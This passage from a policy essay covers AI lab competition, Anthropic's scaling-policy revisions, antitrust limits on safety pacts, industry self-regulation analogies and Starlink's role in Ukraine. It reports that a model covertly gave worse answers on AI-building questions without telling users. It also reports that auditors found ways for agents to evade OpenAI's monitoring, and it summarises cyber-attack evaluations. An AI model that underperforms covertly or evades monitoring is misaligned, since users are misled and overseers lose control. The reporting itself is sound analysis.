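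The record since 2023 fits this pattern. In a post explaining its new policy, Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first one. Some companies also introduced filters similar to the ones Anthropic had developed against biological weapons. The timing supports Anthropic's account, but the labs also faced the same worried governments, so they might have written frameworks anyway.

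The frameworks were easy to adopt because their hardest promises applied only to future models. A lab that promised strong security for a model several generations away did not have to put it in place yet. Anthropic introduced its next level of safeguards in May 2025, at what it calls reasonable cost, but left the requirements for later levels largely undefined.

The frameworks also influenced legislation. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. This may be the most lasting effect of the race to the top, since a lab cannot repeal these laws if a rival ignores them.

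Comparisons between labs are less encouraging. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, grades AI companies on their safety practices about twice a year. In late 2025, its *AI Safety Index* found that even the strongest companies lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight, while the rest were far behind on basic transparency.

The next edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), shows movement in both directions. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. OpenAI took the lead in risk assessment after broadening its tests and working with more outside testers. Three companies failed altogether. Their scores appear in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*:

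| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

The lowest scores are still well below the highest after nearly three years, which suggests that not every lab is copying the safest one. The failing companies come from the United States, China and France, so the problem isn't limited to one country. Mistral finished last even though the European Union has some of the strictest AI rules.

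The index relies on public information and on what companies tell the institute, so it partly measures how much companies disclose. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objected to the method and argued that businesses using its open-weight models can add the safeguards they need. The argument is fair for business customers, but it doesn't address criminals, who can download the same models and will not add safeguards.

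The institute's reviewers also noticed labs copying each other in loosening restrictions. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually gave up earlier bans on military work.

Successful copying can also lead labs to speed up. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if labs kept their old pace. But the lower risk leads them to race faster, so the chance falls only to 66 per cent.

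### Commitments that depend on rivals

Labs have begun to account for competitors in their safety frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly. Even with those conditions, another developer's weak safeguards can give OpenAI a reason to relax its own.

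Anthropic's original policy contained a firmer promise, which did not depend on what other labs did. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy required the company to "temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on the actions of all developers. It says that if one lab paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The policy acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if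 competitors are blazing ahead", a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

In its accompanying post, Anthropic gave further reasons:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous, and longer laboratory studies took so long that newer models appeared before they finished.
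- The American government had moved towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little progress at the federal level.
- One lab might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. A RAND study had found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate the work of top research teams, the policy recommends that a developer show that even a leading state could not steal the model. Anthropic itself promises security research projects, detailed records of its AI development and closer testing, but not that level of protection. It also promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

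Anthropic kept some commitments to delay, but they apply only to extremely capable models and depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can |
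| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

No promise to delay covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, which the models treat as the most dangerous case. The second promise is also hard to trigger. If Anthropic had four competitors, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of showing that it was safe, all four would do so only 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴).

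Gan's model partly supports Anthropic's reasoning. If one of three labs slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals cut the share of computing they use for research only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, compared with 6 per cent if all three slow down. One lab's restraint therefore achieves about 27 per cent of what a common rule would.

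A reduction of 18 percentage points is still large. By a rough calculation from the model, about 14 of those points come from the restrained lab adding almost no danger of its own, and the rest come from its rivals slowing down. This result contradicts the idea that pausing alone is pointless. Anthropic's stronger claim, that a lone pause could make the world less safe, depends on a factor the model leaves out, such as the loss of safety research that would have helped other labs too.

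Rivals may also speed up when one lab slows down. In Gan's model, they do so after a small slowdown if the prize is less than N(N − 2) times what each surviving lab earns anyway, where N is the number of labs. That multiple is 3 for three labs and 15 for five, so a small slowdown is less likely to lead rivals to slow down too when there are more labs.

### The critics' reply

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up AI development, which gives labs another reason to weaken their commitments. Anthropic's decision might start such a cycle even if its reasoning is correct, because other labs can now point to Anthropic as one of the competitors that have not promised to stop.

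Other critics thought the change made all voluntary promises less believable. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any lab's safety promises worthless. Anthropic had always described the policy as open to revision. But a lab has the most to lose from pausing when it is close to needing to, so a promise it can remove at that point offers little protection.

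In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's Heidy Khlaaf argues that Anthropic's policies focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors. She objected to these priorities from the start, and in her view competition exposed an existing weakness.

In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the removal of the pause commitment. The Next Web reported that the signers also accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Anthropic's defence of its February decision does not fully answer that charge, because a lab that races to stay influential also adds to the pressure on other labs.

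Anthropic has continued to revise the policy, and new versions took effect on 2 April, 29 April and 26 May 2026. Frequent revision is useful when the technology changes this quickly, but it makes the policy more like a description of current plans than a commitment outsiders can rely on.

### Withholding Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after dropping the pause commitment, Anthropic announced its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, but withheld it from the public because it considered the model too dangerous. It gave access to software vendors, including Apple, so they could improve their security, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic just released public Mythos-class AI model called Claude Fable, details here*. The February policy set no threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks, so withholding the model seems to have gone beyond what Anthropic had promised.

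Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step takeover of a company's network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish the simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. It could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems.

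OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched that result, also completing The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. By then the institute had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The difference on The Last Ones is weak evidence that Mythos was better at it, because two equally good models could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Its success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of a lead, since no model had completed that simulation before.

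The institute also gave the models shorter tasks with a limit on how much text they could process. Mythos Preview completed the six longest every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth too after the institute removed the limit.

OpenAI had already moved on to GPT-5.6 by late June, so it had a model with similar abilities within three months. The gap was probably less than two months, because the institute still treated Mythos Preview as Anthropic's latest model when it published the comparison. These tests don't show that either model could break into a well-defended organisation, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the models started with access to them.

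Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. AWS (2026) describes it as having Mythos-level abilities. The June export controls interrupted public access until July.

The delay gave the chosen vendors time to find and fix flaws before the public had a Claude model of this kind. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that security teams elsewhere also used the months after April to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. The delay's value depends on how many important flaws defenders fixed and how soon attackers could find the same flaws with another model. If open-weight models trail by the four to seven months that the British institute measured for cyber abilities, they would have reached the level of April's Mythos Preview between August and November, so defenders had a useful but short head start.

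General progress also shortens such a lead. In February the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing by about a third every nine weeks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well ahead of that trend.

Withholding a model sets a lab back much less than pausing development. Anthropic postponed some sales but kept its selected customers and continued to improve Mythos, as the stronger version in the British tests shows. A competitor could not gain nine weeks of research on Anthropic, as it could have during a pause. This helps explain why the company could accept withholding the model but not pausing development.

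Customers still influenced the safeguards when Fable arrived, and their complaints led Anthropic to disclose a restriction but not remove it. At first the model gave deliberately worse answers to some questions about building advanced AI, without telling the user. Dean Ball called this "shockingly hostile", and other developers were angry too. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic quickly changed the system so that Fable would refuse such requests or pass them to a weaker model, and would tell the user.

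OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 in June looks like a competitor copying Anthropic's restraint, but the government had asked for it.

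## Joint commitments between competitors and enforcement from outside

A lab that would lose customers by acting alone might do better by acting with its rivals. If every lab kept the same costly safeguard, or refused the same customer, none would lose business to the others. But each could gain by quietly breaking the agreement, and competition law makes many agreements between rivals illegal.

### When a pact holds together

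Economists developed a standard test for such pacts when studying price cartels. Suppose n equal firms sell identical products and compete only on price. Their pact gives the industry a total profit of π a year, so each firm earns π/n. A firm that breaks the pact by slightly undercutting the others can take all of π for one year. The pact then collapses for good, and competition reduces everyone's profit to zero.

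Let δ be the weight a firm gives to next year's profit compared with this year's. It is close to 1 for a patient firm that expects to stay in business. Keeping the pact is worth π/n this year, δπ/n next year, δ²π/n the year after and so on, which adds up to π/(n(1 − δ)). Breaking it is worth π. Firms keep the pact if π/(n(1 − δ)) is at least π, which simplifies to:

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Three firms need a δ of at least about 0.67 to sustain the pact, and ten need at least 0.9. Suppose the industry earns $3 billion a year under the pact, cheating brings a firm $3 billion, and δ is 0.75. With three firms, each earns $1 billion a year and values the pact at $4 billion, so no firm gains by cheating. With ten, each earns $300 million a year and values the pact at $1.2 billion, so any firm would gain by cheating.

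This assumes that the others notice a breach within a year. If they take k years, the cheater collects π each year until then, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. When k is 2, three firms need a δ of 0.82 and ten need 0.95. A firm soon notices a rival's price cut because it loses sales, but it might not notice for a long time that a rival had skipped safety tests on a model that only the rival's own staff use.

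A pact is even harder to keep when firms are racing for a single prize. Suppose one of the three firms will win a lasting lead worth $100 billion, and cheating raises a firm's chance of winning from a third to a half. The expected gain from cheating is about $17 billion, over four times the value of the pact. The winner also has little reason to fear retaliation, because its rivals can no longer compete. As in the race models, a shared risk of disaster could restrain the firms, but only if they believe the risk is real.

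### What competition law allows

A small membership, inspections and punishment for cheating would strengthen a pact on safety, just as they would strengthen a pact to raise prices. That is a good reason for antitrust authorities to look closely at both.

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal per se, whatever the justification. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union similarly bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". But the EU can excuse an agreement that brings technical progress if consumers get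 a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable to achieving it, and enough competition remains.

| Joint act | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings | Usually lawful if labs leave out prices, release dates and product plans | Usually lawful on the same condition |
| Common safety standards | Usually lawful if the process is open and labs may exceed the standard | Usually lawful if the standard is open and voluntary |
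| Agreed pause | Could be illegal per se as a limit on output | Probably restricts competition, but labs could argue for an exemption |
| Joint refusal to sell | Could be illegal as a group boycott | Probably restricts competition, with a similar route to an exemption |

The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause and notify the other labs, which would then pause work on similar models until the developer had dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little legal risk if each lab decides for itself whether to pause, and a high risk if the labs sign an agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, because one lab's failure would still stop another lab's work. Notification, verification and penalties make a pause effective, but they would also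 help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would endanger the public. Companies have also misused technical cooperation. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

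A joint version of Anthropic's refusal would also be risky. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against dress designers who had jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. Labs that jointly refused to sell surveillance tools could defend this as political protest, which the court has protected when customers boycotted shops. But in 1990 it rejected that defence for lawyers who had refused court appointments until their pay rose. Labs with no financial aim would have a better argument than those lawyers. Each lab can avoid the question by refusing on its own.

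Even a strong defence might not reassure a lab's lawyers. Felstead points out that private plaintiffs can win triple damages, and that federal leniency doesn't bind state attorneys general. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only publicly released ones. The International Center for Law & Economics cites this as a possible effect of antitrust uncertainty, though both labs also had commercial reasons to hide their unreleased models.

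### The request for an exemption

American officials have so far encouraged cooperation in general without saying which safety agreements are lawful. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They opened an inquiry into new ones on 23 February 2026, according to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, called cooperation that helps competition "not only permissible but also encouraged", as Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports. Companies can ask either agency to review a specific plan, but Just Security notes that this often takes months.

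On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Six days later, paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued all four labs, arguing that the slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself or ask for regulation.

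The plaintiffs will have to show that the executives made an agreement, since similar behaviour alone is not enough under American law. Public replies to an essay are weak evidence of an agreement, and a promise to slow down if the others do would be stronger. Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not need an exemption to start work on safety. That may be true for outside inspections, but it is much less certain for an agreed limit on the pace of development.

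Officials responded coldly:

- FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thought they wanted barriers against new competitors.
- The Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.
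- By October the administration was describing the request as "moat-digging", the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* shows.

Earlier in 2026, some senators tried to put a narrow antitrust exemption for AI in the annual defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). Other proposals are also narrower than a general waiver. Lawfare suggests copying the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks. A technology trade group wants the new US collaboration guidelines to include a safe harbour for early-stage work, including AI, according to MLex's *DOJ, FTC should place safe harbors in US collaboration guidelines* (2026).

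Antitrust specialists surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) most commonly preferred guidance to an exemption. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts itself. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that agencies should not trade competition against safety at all. According to the summary of Evan Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer, thinks labs already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

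Ferguson's suspicion is most justified for a limit on the pace of development, because such a limit could preserve the current ranking of labs. It is much less justified for sharing test results or warnings about a dangerous flaw, which would also help smaller labs if the large ones let them take part. An exemption for only that kind of sharing would give the public most of the benefit with little harm to competition.

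### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Even a lawful agreement between competitors may achieve little. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began in Canada in 1985, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Companies promised to follow codes on pollution, accidents and dealings with local communities. But they reported on their own progress, and the association did not expel those that did not meet the codes.

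Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used government records of toxic emissions from chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted by toxicity. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit each year and compared every plant with that figure. This let them follow members and non-members over time without mistaking a large plant for a badly run one.

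Members were dirtier than comparable companies to begin with, and they improved more slowly than non-members after the programme started. King and Lenox found no evidence that joining had sped up members' progress. Total emissions were falling across the industry, so a member could point to its own reductions even while it fell behind. Members and non-members both reported their own emissions, so self-reporting is unlikely to explain the difference.

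King and Lenox concluded that a voluntary programme without penalties attracts companies that want its reputation without the cost of complying. But in 2013 Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated that Responsible Care had cut accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds. An accident can destroy a company's own plant, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on its neighbours, which may explain why members took accidents more seriously. The trade association began requiring outside certification in the 2000s.

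### INPO and the nuclear operators

American nuclear operators made a stricter arrangement after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect every plant. Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the institute is called *Hostages of Each Other*, because an accident at any plant could turn the public and regulators against every operator. American law also requires every reactor operator to contribute, up to a limit, to compensation for a large accident at another operator's plant.

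INPO sends a team, including engineers from other operators, to spend about two weeks at a plant roughly every two years. The team watches people work and checks equipment, then grades the plant. INPO shares the grades with the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting, so an executive with a badly graded plant has to face the others, whose businesses that plant endangers. The operators' joint insurer also uses the grades when setting premiums.

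Peer pressure did not always get plant owners to act. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and its owner did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the owner a damning assessment of its management, and the company's top executives left. According to Rees, the regulator's power to close a plant gave INPO's private criticism much of its force.

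Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year at a typical American reactor in 1980 to one or fewer by the mid-1990s. This is encouraging, but the decline can't all be attributed to INPO, because the regulator also became stricter and every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. INPO also keeps its reports from the public, which helps staff speak frankly but leaves outsiders dependent on the regulator.

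AI labs meet only some of the conditions that helped INPO:

| Condition | Nuclear operators under INPO | AI labs in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One firm's accident hurts the rest | Yes, through regulation, public opinion and shared compensation | Partly, though rivals may also win the firm's customers |
| Experts inspect from inside | Yes, at every plant | At Anthropic and OpenAI, by agreement |
| Poor results cost money | Yes, through insurance and the risk of closure | Very little |
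| Members rarely compete for customers | Yes, most were local monopolies | No |
| Every relevant firm takes part | Yes | No |

The first condition could change quickly. The export controls of June 2026 applied only to Anthropic, so its rivals had little reason to fear its next mistake. They would have a reason if a serious accident led the government to restrict every frontier model.

### Forums, letters and outside assessors

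Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety. Amazon and Meta have since joined. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. Competition law tolerates this kind of cooperation most easily. The forum publishes research and recommended practices, but it has no public system of inspections or penalties like INPO's. Just Security's list of members does not include SpaceXAI or any Chinese lab.

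Employees have cooperated more openly than their companies. In 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for protecting people who warn the public about AI risks. In July 2026, staff from several leading labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", citing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The OpenAI researcher Leo Gao wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

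These letters can show executives that staff at rival labs share their concerns, but they cannot bind a company. They can also create legal trouble. The subscribers' lawsuit treats the July statement as an early sign of coordination. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi reports that Altman had told reporters OpenAI helped draft the statement. That makes it harder to present the statement as a purely private appeal.

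Outside assessors could help detect secret breaches. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

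People with such access can find problems that published policies would not reveal. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. METR reported in October that the researchers had found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. It now monitors these runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

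Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners. But a bank examiner represents an authority that can fine or close the bank, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation and its main sanction is publicity. Elham Tabassi of Brookings told Huamani and Chan (*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026) that outside audits would remain "company-controlled" until the labs made their commitments firm and public. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian lab Cohere, objected that a few labs in one country would end up writing the standards for everyone.

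### What the law adds

A law can bind every firm at once, including those that would never join a pact. It also removes most of the antitrust problem, since Felstead points out that obeying a legal duty is plainly not a conspiracy. American states have started with fairly light duties:

| State law | In force | Main duties for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
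| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, but the developer writes most of that framework itself and can weaken it later if it publishes the change and its reasons. California can therefore punish a lab for violating its framework, but usually not for adopting a weaker one. The Illinois audits should make violations easier to detect, but they won't by themselves make competing labs commit to the same things.

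The fines are also small. If a lab saves $50 million by skipping a safeguard and has a 50 per cent chance of being caught, a fine would have to exceed $100 million to remove the expected gain. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, so the law relies mostly on publicity and the fear of later lawsuits. Its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which leaves out a company as small as Z.ai was in 2025.

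Three federal proposals would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, according to a December 2026 article in Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*. They differ in how much they would require of labs:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. In its original form, thezvi notes, it would also have permanently replaced state rules.
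- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

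The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the labs said they wanted in September, because its speed limit would apply to all of them without an agreement between them. It would also give officials the most discretion, and the shutdown of Fable showed how suddenly they can use a broad power. The MONITOR Act would at least require approval before a model had users who depended on it. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

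American laws would not stop Chinese labs from racing. Amodei has proposed agreements between governments, starting with a ban on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. He thought a general pause would be the hardest to achieve.

### Licensed private verifiers

Governments could also set the safety goals and license private organisations to check whether labs meet them. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Every lab would have to hire a licensed verifier. The government would inspect the verifiers and withdraw the licences of those that did poor work.

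Private verifiers could pay enough to hire people who understand frontier models, and could change their tests faster than an agency can change its rules. They would also keep officials further from a lab's secrets and daily decisions, which should appeal to people who share Patel's fear that a government would misuse a powerful AI regulator. Unlike METR at Anthropic, a verifier would not need the lab's permission to be there.

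Labs would look for a lenient verifier, and verifiers would know it. If the market consists of five large labs, a verifier that angers one of them risks losing a fifth of its potential customers. The government would also need enough expertise to recognise a bad verifier, which weakens the argument that private experts can make up for the government's lack of expertise.

Poor incentives could undermine even honest verifiers. In a 2023 model of these markets, Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han found that paying verifiers only for the violations they catch can discourage them from developing better tests, because labs learn to behave just well enough to pass. They recommend paying verifiers regularly but withholding payment when they miss a danger they should have found.

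A large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that better rules can make auditors more honest. Factories there had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as just within the limit. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state regulator to change the system for a random half of the factories. The regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. The auditors became 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

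Deciding whether an AI model is safe is much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, so a second audit might not reveal whether the first was honest. Assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a common fund would still help, because labs could no longer choose the verifier most likely to approve their models. Anthropic and OpenAI currently select their own assessors.

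## What changes if one company is far ahead

A buyer refused by one AI lab can go to another, because other labs sell models that are about as good. If one lab were far ahead, perhaps because it had automated its own research, buyers could still use weaker models for routine work. But anyone who needed the best model would have no way around that lab's refusal. A satellite company has refused a government from such a position, but no AI lab is known to have done so.

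### Starlink and Crimea, 2022

An hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack knocked out the satellite terminals that Ukraine's army and many civilians used. Ukraine asked Elon Musk for terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and deliveries began two days later. The European Union had nothing similar to offer, according to ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank.

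That September, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones relied on Starlink and lost their connection near the coast. Ukrainian officials urgently asked Musk to activate the service as far as Sevastopol. He refused, and the drones washed ashore. Musk, who made the decision himself, said agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war", Fortune (2023) reported.

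The first published account was wrong on an important point. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography said that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast, and CNN and the Washington Post repeated this. Musk replied that the service had never been on there. Isaacson then accepted that the Ukrainians had mistakenly thought they had coverage, according to Snopes (2023). The Post's correction, quoted in Mediaite's *Walter Isaacson Corrects Reporting on Elon Musk Cutting Ukrainian Military’s Access*, differs slightly from both men's accounts, saying that Musk had disabled coverage near Crimea before the attack began and then refused to activate it.

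Musk later gave another reason, that American sanctions barred SpaceX from serving Crimea without official permission. Snopes asked the US Treasury to confirm this but had received no reply by publication. Musk also said he would have turned the service on if President Biden had ordered it, but that he received no such order.

SpaceX apparently did cut off a service Ukraine was using that same month. Three people told Reuters that Musk ordered engineers to end coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake (*Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory*, reprinted in Daily Asian Age, 2025). Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost contact, artillery units struggled to aim, and Ukrainian troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify any errors.

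Both decisions had immediate effects because Ukraine could not switch to an equivalent network. But Ukraine later retook Beryslav and the city of Kherson, and its sea drones attacked Sevastopol at the end of October. So even a sole supplier's refusal may stop one operation but not the whole campaign.

From California, SpaceX could also switch off coverage in particular areas, a kind of power Anthropic lacked in its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic could neither see nor shut down a model it had delivered to a classified system. A sole supplier of AI would have SpaceX's kind of control only if it ran the model on computers it controlled.

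### Contracts and alternatives

Governments first tried to put Musk's help under contract. In June 2023 the Pentagon announced that it was buying Starlink services for Ukraine, according to Inquirer Technology's *SpaceX's Starlink wins Pentagon contract for satellite services to Ukraine* (2023). By December 2024, Pentagon contracts also gave 3,000 terminals access to Starshield, a more secure military version, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine’s Access to Starshield* (2024).

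The contracts did not settle who controlled the service. On 14 October 2026, a Ukrainian communications specialist reported that Starshield terminals no longer worked above about 160 kilometres an hour, which made them useless on fast drones. The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports that Ukraine's forces had received no warning.

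For days, the public could not tell whether a company or a government had grounded Ukraine's drones. *Musk Ordered Starlink Slowdown That Blindsided Ukraine* (Ward, Andrews and Dawsey, 2026) cites officials and others who said Musk had ordered the Starlink limit. Both he and President Trump were angry about Ukrainian attacks on Russian refineries. But Musk wrote publicly that the US military and ultimately the president decided any limits. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Ordered Starlink Movement Limit Affecting Ukraine Drones, WSJ Reports* (2026), Trump said he did not know who was responsible, and Hegseth said the Pentagon had given no such instruction. CBS News' *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service* (2026) reports that Musk eventually admitted SpaceX had restricted the service over drone strikes, and that Ukraine said it was back to normal.

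Building an alternative to Starlink has been slow. Germany began paying for Ukraine to use the French company Eutelsat's network in about 2024. A year later Eutelsat had fewer than a thousand terminals there, while Starlink had roughly 50,000, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany funds Eutelsat internet in Ukraine as Musk tensions rise*. Via Satellite's *Is Europe Moving Fast Enough to Close its Space Defense Gaps?* gives a more recent estimate of 300,000 Starlink terminals, a third of them with the defence forces. Ukraine seems to have become more dependent on Starlink after the refusals, because nothing else worked as well.

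The European Union proposed its own network, IRIS², in February 2022, before the Crimea refusal. Doubts about Musk and the American government have since made the project more urgent. According to *Europe builds its own satellite networks to rival Starlink* (ten Houten, 2026), the network will have 348 satellites, with the first launches planned for 2029 and service from 2030. The American ambassador to the EU has threatened "devastating" measures if European plans for radio frequencies harm Starlink. Customers who want to leave a sole supplier may therefore also face opposition from its home government.

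### The case for one leading project

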